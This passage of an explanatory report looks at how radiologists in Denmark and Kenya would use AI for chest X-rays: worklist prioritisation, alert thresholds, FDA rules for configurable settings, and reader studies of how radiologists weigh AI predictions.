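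This was the first of the five ideas, and it has two problems that Zając and colleagues do not discuss. Senior radiologists would still have to approve the juniors' reports, so the scheme would save less of their time than it seems. The least experienced readers would also get the diseased X-rays that the AI had missed and put in the "normal" pile, many of them presumably subtle. The researchers could not ask Kenyan juniors about this, because all the junior radiologists in the study were Danish.

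How much this matters depends on how often the software misses disease. In a 2024 press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the Danish radiologist Louis Lind Plesner says such algorithms miss very few abnormal chest X-rays. Plesner's group studied 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals to estimate in how many normal X-rays AI could safely rule out disease. The group has a bolder use in mind than the Kenyan proposal does, since the AI would issue the normal report and no doctor would read the image.

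The second problem is choosing which X-ray to read next. Radiologists know little about an image until they open it, so they rely heavily on information from other people. Doctors phone about urgent patients, including at night. Radiographers pass on notes from the ordering doctor, and experienced ones sometimes recognise a dangerous finding and call the radiologist, although they are not allowed to report on images. At three Kenyan sites, secretaries or radiographers told the radiologist which patients were waiting, often to take the report back to their doctor. Radiologists read those patients' X-rays after the emergencies but before all the others.

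Phone calls interrupt the work and do not always mean that a patient is in danger. At the Kenyan imaging clinic, calls piled up around five o'clock because the places that had ordered the X-rays were about to close. Radiologists preferred an urgency mark in the PACS. At the Kenyan specialised hospital, a red mark meant the report was due within an hour or two, while non-urgent examinations could take 24 hours. Five of the nine sites had no way to mark urgency in the PACS. A sixth, the hospital with the backlog of 500, did, but staff marked every examination as urgent, so radiologists ignored the mark. At a smaller Kenyan hospital, the radiologist skimmed all the scanned referrals before deciding where to start.

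So AI would be prioritising a list that people have already sorted, fairly well in some places and badly in others. The phone calls and marks cannot flag an emergency that the ordering doctor did not suspect. Radiologists at six sites, three of them general hospitals, wanted AI to screen incoming X-rays for such emergencies.

The usual example of an urgent finding was a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist at the Kenyan specialised hospital pointed out that a nodule that has been in the lung for months can wait until after the weekend, even though it may be cancer. Other findings are urgent only in some patients. Air in the abdomen is expected after an operation, but in a routine X-ray it needs immediate action. A tool with one fixed list of urgent findings would therefore raise many pointless alarms on a surgical ward. Radiologists who learned to ignore a mark that was always on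 would probably learn to ignore these alarms too.

### Interpreting the image

The radiologists estimated that a simple chest X-ray took between 30 seconds and 5 minutes from selection to report, and a complex one 5 to 15 minutes. More specialised readers were generally faster. Nobody timed them, but if the estimates are roughly right, a tool that takes 30 seconds of attention could double the time spent on the easiest cases.

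The third problem is ambiguity. A chest X-ray flattens everything in the chest into one image, and different diseases can look the same on it. A senior radiologist in Kenya, sitting with two colleagues, said that each of the three would give a different opinion. Radiologists ask each other when they are unsure, but how easily they can do so varies a great deal. At one Danish general hospital, the PACS had a messaging function that let radiologists send difficult images to a colleague straight away. At a Kenyan hospital, three radiologists shared a room and read out identification numbers to each other. The only radiologist at the Kenyan imaging clinic consulted a friend in the United States.

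Radiologists at six sites wanted AI to give a second opinion on difficult cases and to point out subtle findings they might overlook. They saw little value in help with obvious findings, and one who had evaluated a chest X-ray tool said it would not be faster for these. A specialist at the Danish specialised hospital saw no need for AI to detect pneumothorax, the usual example of a finding to prioritise, because it is common and easy to see in the post-surgery X-rays that the specialist read.

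That fits the arithmetic of missed cases. Another radiologist at the same hospital had a less sound hope, that the AI's agreement would take them from 95% to 100% sure. Agreement justifies that increase only if the software and the radiologist tend to make mistakes on different X-rays. Otherwise, it makes the radiologist more confident without improving the diagnosis.

Zając and colleagues argue that small, short-staffed sites had more use for this kind of support because a colleague's opinion was harder to get there. The reasoning makes sense, but their own results support it only weakly. Radiologists asked for decision support at only two of the four such sites they name. Radiologists at both specialised hospitals and at the Kenyan hospital with ten radiologists also asked for it.

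The fourth problem is that gathering information about the patient takes time. If a referral does not mention an injury, the radiologist may look for pneumonia and miss a broken rib. Earlier X-rays are even more valuable. A radiologist at the Danish imaging clinic called them gold, because a spot that looks the same as it did five years ago is not cancer. But someone has to open the old images one by one and find the same spot in each. The patient's medical record contains other useful information, such as test results and the course of treatment. At every site the record system was separate from the PACS, with little or no connection between them, and some of the smaller Kenyan sites had no electronic records. Radiologists with access to a record usually opened it only for the most complex cases.

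The radiologists imagined AI that would fetch earlier X-rays, find the same nodule in each and show how it had changed. One suggested comparing the last five X-rays. They also wanted AI to take over simple measurements, such as dividing the width of the heart by the width of the chest. A ratio above 0.5 suggests an enlarged heart.

Requests for comparison with old images came from all five sites that divide their worklists by specialty or type of image, and from none of the four with a single list. The numbers are tiny, but this is some of the better evidence in the study that needs vary with a site's organisation and not with its country. Perhaps larger hospitals have more old images to compare. This request also requires AI the least, because ordinary software can do part of the job by fetching an old X-ray and putting it next to the new one.

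### Writing the report

In Denmark, only radiologists may interpret and report chest X-rays. Two Kenyan medical associations similarly told hospitals in June 2026, after a High Court ruling, to use only licensed specialists for radiology reporting, including for images read remotely, according to Radio Generation's *Hospitals warned as medical bodies tighten rules on radiology reporting* (2026). They accepted AI only as support for those specialists.

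A report usually describes what is on the image, explains what it means for the patient and recommends what to do next. The fifth problem is to tailor the report to its reader. One radiologist sometimes mentioned harmless findings so that the ordering doctor would not think they had been overlooked. The radiologist at the Kenyan imaging clinic also reads X-rays for clinics elsewhere in the country and adapts reports to their staff, who in remote places are often nurses and clinical officers, not doctors. If the radiologist writes "pneumonia", they will give a child antibiotics even if the child has no cough or fever. So the radiologist describes what the image might show and asks them to check for particular symptoms.

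This case shows how the same accurate finding could help patients in one clinic and harm them in another. A tool that sent just the word "pneumonia" straight to a remote clinic would leave out the part of the report that protects the child.

The radiologists wanted AI software that would check their finished reports against the X-rays. Unlike ordinary decision support, it would show them something only after they had finished, and only if the report and image disagreed. That would catch oversights and transcription errors, but it wouldn't tell a radiologist what a nurse in a distant clinic needs to know. Zając and colleagues acknowledge that they explored reporting in less depth than the other two stages. They interviewed only a few of the doctors who order X-rays and left those interviews out of the study, so it doesn't include the views of the people who read the reports.

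*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (2024) describes an example of such checking. Commercial software compared 25,104 X-rays from two hospitals with the radiologists' reports and found discrepancies in 5,289 cases (21%). A radiologist working for the vendor's service reviewed these and judged that 47 contained a clinically relevant missed finding. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35, including 25 lung nodules and 6 collapsed lungs.

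Finding 35 real oversights benefits those patients, but the software raised about 150 alerts for each one. The hospitals' radiologists avoided nearly all of these alerts only because someone else sorted them first. Radiologists in Denmark and Kenya imagined a quiet assistant, but without that person to sort the alerts, the software would interrupt them at every fifth report.

### The AI tools they already had

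Thirteen of the 18 radiologists had tried AI tools, but only one used AI in daily practice. This was a senior radiologist at the Danish specialised hospital and a self-described technology enthusiast. Zając's thesis includes a photograph of a mouse pad at one hospital advertising an AI system that nobody there used.

Some of the radiologists had encountered AI only in a pilot or a research project, and others had used tools for mammograms, so it would be wrong to conclude that 12 of the 13 had tried AI for chest X-rays and rejected it. Two Danish hospitals had software available for chest CT that could detect findings, correct for motion and build 3D models. The participants had not encountered any tools that distributed work, picked out emergencies or checked reports.

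The AI4XRAY project had chosen two functions for its AI before the fieldwork began. Its official title mentions "prioritization and decision support", and the University of Copenhagen's announcement of the project, *New AI system will detect critical heart and lung diseases faster*, describes both. The researchers told participants that they had no preconceived ideas about what the AI should do, but they had most reason to listen for wishes that matched these functions, which were emergency detection and second opinions. The other three wishes are therefore perhaps more informative.

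Radiologists' wishes had limited influence on the product. According to Zając's thesis, delays in labelling the training images had led by February 2024 to talk of narrowing the project to a few findings, which might exclude some of the radiologists' ideas. The researchers did develop prioritisation and decision support further in the prototype that Zając and colleagues tried out with radiologists in both countries.

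No participant mentioned large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The project was planned before ChatGPT appeared, and the fieldwork ended about three months after, in February 2023. Radiologists asked today would probably have more ideas about text, such as a summary of the patient's record to read before they open the X-ray. A language model could write one in seconds if it had access to the record. At these nine sites, someone would first have had to connect the record system to the PACS, or in some places buy one. Sundhedsstyrelsen reports that AI in medical imaging has since moved from research into clinical use, but still lists integrating it into clinical workflows as one of the difficulties.

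## An AI prototype tried by 13 radiologists in Denmark and Kenya

The AI4XRAY project built a prototype with its two planned functions, prioritisation and decision support. In their 2024 design study, *It depends*, Zając and colleagues showed the prototype to radiologists and let them change its settings. The title comes from how radiologists began their answers when the researchers asked which findings the AI should detect.

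### Three versions and 19 sessions

The researchers held 19 sessions with 13 radiologists, averaging an hour each. Seven of the radiologists work in Kenya, at three general hospitals, a specialised hospital and an imaging clinic. The other six work at a Danish specialised hospital, and one of them also works at a Danish imaging clinic. The researchers had trouble getting access to more Danish sites, so the study includes no Danish general hospital. Nine participants were senior radiologists, and the four juniors all worked at the Danish specialised hospital.

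The first version was a set of drawings of possible screens, which the researchers showed to the seven Kenyans. The second and third were working web applications that imitated a DICOM viewer, a program for displaying medical images, and included a worklist. They displayed real, anonymised chest X-rays and the output of a neural network that the project's engineers had trained. The radiologists chose which X-ray to read next, read it without AI and then with it, and adjusted the settings to suit their practice. All six Danish radiologists tried a working version, but only two Kenyans did, one at the specialised hospital and one at the general hospital with ten radiologists. No one tried it at the smallest Kenyan sites, where radiologists have the fewest colleagues to ask for a second opinion.

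The sessions recorded radiologists' judgements about a prototype. The researchers did not measure whether the AI changed a diagnosis or saved time, and no patient was waiting for a report, so the study can't show any effect on patients. Zając and colleagues also don't report how accurate the network was, so it is hard to tell which complaints about false alerts concern this network and which come from experience with other tools. Wilson, Natali and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* that prospective studies of clinical AI tools in real settings are scarce.

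Two of the researchers attached 260 codes, or short labels, to what the radiologists had said and grouped them into ten themes, which they call dependencies. Before coding, they had drawn three categories from their fieldwork: type of site, expertise, and the context of the patient and the situation. The results largely follow these categories, so it is not very surprising that they agree with the field study, in which Zając and colleagues tie usefulness to the same features. The design study does not report how many radiologists held each view, and some of the dependencies seem to rest on comments from one or two people.

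Each dependency links one of four things that someone has to configure to a feature of the local setting.

| What someone has to configure | Options in the prototype | What the right choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Prioritisation, decision support | Type of clinic; user's expertise |
| Which findings it looks for | A list of findings to switch on or off | Type of clinic; user's expertise; patient |
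| Its decision threshold | One for all findings, or one for each | Medical definitions; user's expertise; patient; user's situation |
| How it shows its reasons | Heat map, box, arrow | Medical knowledge of what the finding looks like |

### What the AI does

A senior radiologist at the busy Kenyan specialised hospital considered prioritisation the most relevant function, but only when the list of X-rays was long. With five X-rays waiting, this radiologist would reach the last one in 20 minutes anyway. At that pace, the last of 100 would wait more than six hours, and it might be the one with the critical finding. In the queue model, too, prioritisation helps only when the list is long.

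The radiologist at the Danish imaging clinic worried about missing something. Once an X-ray there has been reported, nobody looks at it again until the patient comes back weeks or years later, perhaps with a tumour that was visible on the first image. The radiologist wanted software that would read the finished report and point out what was missing. Zając and colleagues call this quality assurance and suggest it for small clinics that mostly see outpatients. The prototype didn't have this function, so the radiologists couldn't try it.

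Most X-rays at such a clinic are normal, so false alerts would probably far outnumber missed tumours. Setting a high threshold for alerts, or checking only for nodules, would limit the number of false alerts.

Cost could also limit how much a hospital uses AI. A senior radiologist at the Kenyan hospital with ten radiologists saw no harm in a second opinion on every case, but asked whether the cost would force the hospital to use AI on only some images. Zając and colleagues worry that decision support for every X-ray and every finding would be too expensive for the places that could benefit most, such as rural hospitals without enough radiologists.

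Within one hospital, senior and junior radiologists wanted different things from the AI. Seniors usually read a chest X-ray in a minute or two and did not want to go back over every image to check the AI's output. They preferred to be alerted only when they had missed something. Juniors may spend tens of minutes on one X-ray, and they learn by reporting. One Danish junior would form an opinion first, then look at the AI's findings and re-examine any disagreement, and said they liked to be "almost overwhelmed by data". These preferences don't show who reads more accurately with AI. Finding that out takes an experiment with radiologists of different seniority.

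### Which findings it looks for

False alerts add up when software looks for many findings. Suppose it checks for 20, each with 98% specificity and independent errors. The chance that a healthy patient's X-ray raises no alert is 0.98^20, or 67%, so about a third of healthy patients would get at least one false alert. With five findings, about one in ten would. A site therefore has good reason to leave out findings it doesn't need.

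The findings an AI needs to detect depend partly on the site's patients. In a private clinic, most X-rays are normal and the rest usually show pneumonia, according to the radiologist who works at both Danish sites. A trauma centre sees more collapsed lungs and bleeding into the chest. At a specialised hospital, many patients have cancer or a chronic disease, or have just had an operation. Zając and colleagues conclude that the AI should detect the findings common at the site.

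That rule seems too simple. Pneumonia is more common than tumours at the Danish clinic, but the radiologist there worries about missing a tumour. A better criterion would be how often readers miss a finding and how much harm that does, and a site can't learn either by counting its most frequent diagnoses.

How useful the AI is also depends on the radiologist's experience. Senior radiologists complained that the prototype and other tools they had tried kept flagging obvious findings, which took time to check even when the AI was right. A senior radiologist at one of the small Kenyan hospitals thought such output might help a first- or second-year trainee, but not an experienced specialist.

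The AI's usefulness also depends on the patient. On one X-ray, the AI had correctly marked a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung. A Danish radiologist pointed out that the X-ray might not be urgent, because all three problems could be already known and smaller than a week earlier. In that case, the doctors would have ordered the X-ray to monitor the treatment. A tool that analyzes each image in isolation would still move this patient to the front of the queue at every follow-up.

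Another Danish radiologist would give outpatients priority for some findings, because a doctor on the ward has probably already looked at an inpatient's X-ray. The software could make this distinction fairly easily, since it needs only the patient's location. It would also need the earlier images or the medical record to recognise a shrinking collapsed lung.

*CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of written reasoning by radiologists and trainees about 50,312 chest X-rays, suggests how much a patient's history helps. Where a history or other clinical context was available, readings that referred to it were 4.5 percentage points more accurate. Readers chose when to refer to it, so the context may not have caused the whole difference. The difference was reversed for some findings and largest for collapsed lung, enlarged heart and lung opacity (a white area in the lung). In these three conditions,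 the X-ray request often names or implies the diagnosis. This helps the person reading the image, but it also means the ordering doctor already suspects the problem, so an alert adds less.

### The decision threshold

A Danish senior radiologist would set a low threshold for a collapsed lung, to find every case, and a higher one for fibrosis (scarring of the lung), which is not critical. A Kenyan senior radiologist drew a similar contrast between a collapsed lung and pneumonia. A doctor may treat a suspected infection even if the X-ray looks normal, but a collapsed lung may need a chest tube, and the radiologist called it "a do-or-die call".

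Simple decision theory supports them. Suppose that the software's score is a true probability, p, that the patient has the condition. Let H be the harm that an alert prevents if the patient has it, and C the cost of a false alert. On average an alert is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that the best threshold is

p = C / (C + H).

If finding one collapsed lung is worth 99 false alerts, the software should flag every image with more than a 1% chance of showing one. If finding one case of fibrosis is worth only four, the threshold should be 20%. Finding pneumonia is worth few false alerts when the doctor will treat the patient anyway. The same is true of a finding in an inpatient when the ward staff have already seen the image.

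At the Kenyan specialised hospital, few doctors are on call at the weekend and Mondays are busy, so an X-ray left unread on Friday waits much longer. H is therefore larger on Friday, and a radiologist there suggested lowering the threshold before the weekend so that no critical finding would be left waiting. Evidence from a tool in daily use also suggests that the value of AI changes over the week. Ridder and colleagues report that radiologists in the German network of ten institutions named support outside normal hours, such as on night shifts, as one of the main benefits.

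However, a lower threshold doesn't give the radiologist more time on Friday. If the radiologist can read 20 more X-rays before going home and the software flags 30, ten flagged patients still wait until Monday. Sorting the list by score and reading from the top until time runs out might work better, and it requires no threshold. The software would then have to compare scores across findings, so that a possible collapsed lung came before a definite case of fibrosis.

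Juniors and the seniors who supervise them both leaned towards a high threshold for juniors, because uncertain output could confuse a learner and create more work for the supervisor. This conflicts with the view of the junior who enjoyed getting a lot of data. A high threshold might also make the AI less useful to juniors, because the findings it is surest of are probably often ones they can see without help. One Kenyan radiologist with administrative experience wanted each senior to choose their own threshold, because radiologists in the same department differ in ability.

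Finally, the software depends on shared definitions of the findings it reports. Radiologists in Denmark and Kenya differ in how they use "infiltration" and "consolidation", two words for areas where the lung looks denser than normal. A junior Danish radiologist could not settle on a threshold for "vascular changes" because the label might refer to a widened aorta or to congestion in the small vessels. Adjusting the threshold changes how often the software reports a finding but cannot clarify what the finding means. The engineers and radiologists who label the training images have to agree on that well before anyone sets a threshold.

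### How the AI shows its reasons

The prototype could mark a finding with a heat map that coloured part of the image, a box around the finding, or an arrow pointing to it. A senior Danish radiologist preferred the heat map for a collapsed lung, which covers a large area, and the box for a fracture, where a heat map becomes too blurry. Radiologists also needed to see the X-ray without any overlay to judge whether the AI was right.

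All three methods show where the AI found something, which only partly explains its conclusion. A box around a white patch doesn't explain why the software reports pneumonia and not a tumour. The researchers recorded only which display radiologists preferred, so the study doesn't show whether matching the display to the finding made their readings more accurate.

The quality of these displays depends partly on decisions made years earlier. In the thesis, Zając writes that the radiologists who labelled the project's training images at first marked the location of each finding. Some radiologists the project depended on found this too tedious, so the team dropped the step. A network can still learn to recognise findings from images without marked locations, but it has to infer their positions, and its boxes tend to be less exact. The labellers also used screens below diagnostic quality, and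 the less experienced among them may have missed subtle findings, which are the ones senior radiologists most wanted help with.

### Letting users choose

Zając and colleagues draw four recommendations from the ten dependencies. Users should be able to choose the function, the findings, the thresholds and the display. The paper distinguishes configuration before use, which covers design decisions made before the software enters a clinic, from configuration in use, which covers later adjustments. Those design decisions limit what users can adjust later. For example, a radiologist can switch off a finding but can't add one that the engineers never trained the network to detect.

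The choice of display carries the least risk, because one radiologist's preference for boxes affects nobody else. But where radiologists share a worklist, the department has to decide together whether to use the AI's prioritisation. If one radiologist follows the AI's order and another reads images in order of arrival, flagged patients lose part of the benefit. Zając and colleagues partly recognise this problem when they say that personal preferences matter only once the function suits the clinic.

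Switching off "obvious" findings can also do harm. A specialist at the Danish specialised hospital said during the fieldwork that a collapsed lung was easy to see. But in the double-reading study at two other hospitals, the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 oversights, six of which were collapsed lungs. If the AI silently checked the finished report, radiologists could keep such findings switched on without having to look at its output for every image.

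Adjustable thresholds are the hardest recommendation to carry out, because radiologists could not tell what changing a threshold would do. The researchers added an estimate of false alerts to the last version of the prototype, but both seniors and juniors still found the effect hard to imagine in practice. A Danish junior called the setting "a bit arbitrary". The Kenyan senior at the specialised hospital wanted to try the setting and see how many cases the AI missed or wrongly flagged.

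Innolitics, a consulting firm for medical software, summarises the tests that a company submitted to the FDA for a commercial product that flags spinal fractures on chest X-rays. Raising the threshold from 0.38 to 0.48 increased the specificity only from 89.0% to 90.9%, which reduced the false alerts from about 35 to 29 among the 317 X-rays without a fracture. A radiologist who moved a slider by a tenth of its length would probably expect a bigger change. The formula above also works only if a score of 0.38 means a 38% chance of disease, but a neural network's raw scores often don't match the actual probability.

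Users who adjust thresholds by trial and error will tend to set them too high for rare conditions. Suppose a site takes 50 X-rays a day and one patient in 100 has the condition. If a radiologist lowers the threshold, raising sensitivity from 85% to 95% and cutting specificity from 90% to 75%, the software will raise about seven more false alerts every day and one more correct alert every 20 days. The radiologist will notice the extra false alerts within a day but may need months to notice the benefit.

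A site could instead test the settings on its own past images. *Methods and Systems for Tuning a Static Model* (2021), a patent application at the European Patent Office, describes software that runs an unchanged model on a set of medical images, calculates its performance at several preset thresholds and selects one. Running such software on last month's X-rays could show a radiologist how many alerts each setting would have raised. To count missed cases as well, the site would need a reference answer for each image. The original report is the easiest to get, but it leaves out whatever the radiologist overlooked.

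### Rules for adjustable settings

In the United States, users can choose only among options that the manufacturer has built into a device and the FDA has allowed on the market. For example, the FDA (2025) cleared Annalise Enterprise as triage software. The clearance summary in Innolitics' *Annalise Enterprise* gives test results for five findings, far fewer than the 124 in the product's European version. The manufacturer tested the software on 3,252 past cases and reported sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds, called operating points. A short list of tested operating points is safer than a slider because the manufacturer has measured the error rates at each one.

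The software also never lowers a priority that staff have already assigned to an image. This limits the harm a badly chosen threshold can do to patients a doctor has marked as urgent, but other unflagged patients may still wait longer because flagged images go first.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, contains the most detailed official advice. The agency recommends that manufacturers describe every element a user can configure, such as heat maps and alert thresholds. They should say who chooses the settings, what training that person needs, and whether a setting applies to a patient, a site or a whole hospital network. They should also report performance at each operating point, including for subgroups of patients, and explain when to use each one.

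The FDA also wants users to be able to tell which operating point is active. If a radiologist raises the threshold for nodules and a colleague then takes over the workstation, the colleague may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the lungs are clear, even though the software would have raised one at the usual setting. The agency warns more generally that users who misunderstand or never receive information about an AI device may not be able to use it safely.

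None of this advice is binding, and the draft is nearly two years old. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA now lists the final version among its top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Triage software must already meet some binding requirements. The labelling rules reproduced in Innolitics' *AIMI-Triage CXR PTX* require a manufacturer to describe the intended patients, the users and their training, the situations in which the device may fail, and the results of performance tests.

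Manufacturers face different rules when they change the device itself, for example by retraining the model. If the FDA authorises a plan for such changes in advance, the manufacturer can make them without a new submission. The agency issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Such a plan might allow a company to adapt a tool to new sites over time.

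Hospitals and their radiologists may also disagree about who should control the settings. The Kenyan radiologist who wanted colleagues to choose their own thresholds works at a private hospital, where, the radiologist said, patients go to court far more often than in the public sector. This radiologist expected that if the administration bought such software, it would insist on settings that "catch it all", which would irritate some radiologists. The hospital could then point to its cautious settings in court, but the false alerts would take up radiologists' time and lead them to dismiss alerts. A radiologist who raised the threshold and then missed a tumour might also have to defend that choice.

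In the thesis, Zając proposes presetting the thresholds to suit the site and then letting radiologists adjust them for each finding. A hospital could combine this with a fixed upper limit on the threshold for the few findings that can kill within hours. Its medical director and radiologists would still have to agree on a limit for nodules, which account for both missed cancers and a great many false alerts.

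## An experiment on which radiologists gain from AI

A department that can afford decision support for only some of its radiologists has to guess who will benefit most. The usual guess is junior radiologists, and a senior radiologist who tried the AI4XRAY prototype in Kenya thought so too.

Earlier studies have found mixed results on whether AI helps less experienced doctors more. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, a 2021 review of chest imaging, cites six studies in which less experienced doctors gained more from AI and two in which more experienced doctors did. In *The virtual reference radiologist* (2024), readers with little experience improved most, but the improvement across all readers was not statistically significant. *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* compared 111 radiologists, whose scores averaged about 600. With AI, juniors scored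 20 points higher, intermediates 25 and seniors 17. Everyone read 50 X-rays without AI and then 50 different ones with it, so practice or easier cases could explain some of the gain.

### 140 radiologists and 15 findings

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of AI on each of 140 radiologists separately, using 324 past cases from Stanford's hospitals. For each chest X-ray, radiologists gave the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or a rib fracture. One of the 15 was whether the X-ray was abnormal. In the AI condition, they saw the probabilities from CheXpert, a neural network for chest X-rays, but no boxes or heat maps.

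Teleradiology companies supplied 107 of the radiologists, who each read 30 cases with AI and 30 others without it. The other 33 worked for Vinmec, a Vietnamese hospital group. They read the same 60 cases four times, with and without AI and with and without the patient's history. The sessions were two weeks apart so that the radiologists would forget the images.

The reference answer was the average probability given by five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital. If the experts averaged 95 and a reader said 80, the reader's error was 15 points. The effect of AI on a reader is their average error without AI minus their average error with it, so a positive number means the AI helped. Because 60 cases give a noisy estimate, the researchers pulled each reader's result towards the group average. The reference is still an opinion, so a reader who saw something the five experts had missed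 would be recorded as having a larger error.

The effects ranged from 1.4 points better to 1.3 points worse. These numbers are small partly because most findings are absent from most X-rays and easy to rule out. Without AI, readers' average errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. The middle half of readers were within about two points of each other, so a change of 1.4 could move someone well up or down the ranking. The effects were larger for judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, ranging from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse.

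### Experience did not predict who gained

Yu and colleagues asked the radiologists about their years of experience, whether they specialised in chest imaging and whether they had used AI tools before. None of the three, alone or combined, predicted who gained from AI. When the researchers used all three to split 136 radiologists into two groups, the group they expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the other by 0.09. A perfect predictor would have separated a group that gained 0.47 points from one that lost 0.36. The confidence intervals do not rule out a modest effect of experience, but experience probably explains little of the variation.

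Readers' accuracy without AI was no better at predicting how much they gained from it. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure both skill and gain, each extra point of unassisted error seemed to add about 0.3 points of benefit. When they used separate cases, the association was no longer significant. Luck can produce the first result. If one of two equally good readers has bad luck on the unassisted cases, that reader will look weak at first and will probably do better next time, with or without AI. Studies that rank readers by their own test scores can easily mistake this improvement for a benefit of AI, but grouping readers by years of training avoids the problem.

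Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, did find some pattern in a larger set of 227 radiologists from the same project. Martin counted each judgement as right or wrong and also measured calibration, here the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and accuracy. Radiologists gained more from AI if they were less accurate than others with similar calibration, or better calibrated than others with similar accuracy. The differences were about 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points per standard deviation, and average accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Neither association was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists, and calibration no longer predicted gains when Martin measured it in another common way. Even if the pattern is real, a department can't tell from a radiologist's job title how well calibrated they are.

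### What the AI's errors did to readers

The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered much more than anything Yu and colleagues knew about the reader.

| Distance between the AI's prediction and the experts' average | Average effect on readers, in points |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | 0.7 better |
| 20 to 40 | 1.5 worse |
| 40 to 60 | 3.6 worse |
| 60 to 80 | 6.6 worse |
| Over 80 | 16.8 worse |

Errors above 80 points were very rare. The AI was within 20 points of the experts on roughly 82% of the judgements, but the gains on those were so small that losses on the other 18% nearly cancelled them. The pattern did not hold for every finding, and it was reversed for pneumonia.

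Predictions that were too high did more harm than those that were too low. When the AI's prediction was 20 to 40 points above the experts', readers got 2.9 points worse, but when it was 20 to 40 points below, they got 2.7 points better. Perhaps readers' own estimates were often too high, so a low prediction pulled them in the right direction. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring how readers think from these patterns, since the AI's errors may be correlated with other features of a case. Still, false alarms seem to reduce readers' accuracy as well as take up their time.

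### How radiologists weigh the AI's advice

The data came from an experiment that three economists and a computer scientist designed to study how people combine AI predictions with their own judgement. The latest version of their analysis, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), covers all 227 radiologists and concentrates on two broad radiological findings: airspace opacity (white areas in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

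CheXpert's area under the curve was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of its prediction and the radiologist's own would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's prediction brought the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to it, but their average accuracy did not improve, and they took 4% longer. Giving them the patient's history, which CheXpert never saw, reduced their error by 4%.

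The average effect was flat because gains and losses offset each other. Radiologists improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and got worse when its prediction was intermediate. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure, and harmed those who had been confident, usually correctly, that there was nothing to see. 48% of the radiologists improved.

Extra information should never make a person who uses it correctly less accurate on average. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how readers update:

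log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The odds are p / (1 − p), and the AI evidence is the factor by which the AI's prediction should change them. An ideal reader has b = d = 1 and counts only the information the AI adds to their own reading. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so readers gave the AI far less weight than their own judgement. Underweighting alone would only waste useful advice, because a reader who moves too little in the right direction still gets closer to the correct answer.

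The harm comes from a different mistake, in which readers treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients, and a radiologist sees a vague shadow and puts the chance at 20%. The AI then reports 50%. Those odds are nine times the odds for an average patient, so in the model the radiologist moves to 34%. If the AI's estimate was based on the same shadow, it added no information, and the radiologist should have stayed at 20%. Giving the AI's estimate full weight would have been worse, raising the radiologist's to 69%. The Danish radiologist who hoped to become certain when the AI agreed risked the same double counting.

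The participants had already read about the AI's performance and studied 50 example cases. Longer experience seems to change how often radiologists follow AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists who read over 100,000 scans during the rollout of a tool for detecting lung clots. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, and by the second year only 12%, though some individuals rejected half. Patient mortality did not change. Accepting more of the AI's advice does not necessarily mean using it better, because a radiologist who gives the AI more weight but still counts the same shadow twice could become less accurate.

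### When to hand a case to the AI or the radiologist

Agarwal and colleagues also used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate who should decide it: the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist after seeing the prediction. They set the cost of a human reading at $10 and estimated from the radiologists' choices that a false alarm is half as bad as a miss.

For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than about $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI decides the cases it is confident about, and radiologists read the rest. The most accurate version of this division reduces the harm from errors and saves $4.90 of the $10, compared with having unassisted radiologists read every case. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own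 reading, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the prediction.

This is a good argument against showing every prediction to every reader, but less convincing as a plan for a hospital. The calculation treats one finding at a time. If the AI rules out an opacity and a radiologist still has to check the same X-ray for a broken rib, the hospital saves little. Approved tools also do not usually make decisions alone. And radiologists who knew they were getting only the difficult cases might read them differently, which Agarwal and colleagues leave to later work. Marking where the AI detected something might also reduce double counting, because the radiologist could check whether it was the shadow they had already noticed.

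### Why juniors may still want AI

Juniors may still be right to ask for help despite these results. A junior who spends twenty minutes on one X-ray may value a tool that settles a doubt or teaches them something, even if their final answer is no closer to the experts'. The findings also may not apply to first-year trainees, because the participants were working radiologists, half of them with more than six years of experience.

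Like other reader studies, the experiment also left out radiologists' usual workload. Participants had no time limit and spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each case. A senior rushing through a long list may overlook a nodule that they would have found in the experiment, so AI might help seniors more at work than it did in the experiment.

No one supervised the readings, either. In a hospital, the senior who approves a junior's report would catch some of the errors that AI prevents. AI would then leave the senior with less to correct, but the final reports might be no more accurate. Supervision could also protect patients when the AI misleads a junior, unless the senior sees the same output and makes the same mistake.

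Yu and colleagues suggest testing each radiologist with and without the tool on cases like those of local patients. That would be fairer than relying on seniority, but it would take many readings, since even 60 cases per person gave noisy results.

### Brain aneurysms at Northwell Health

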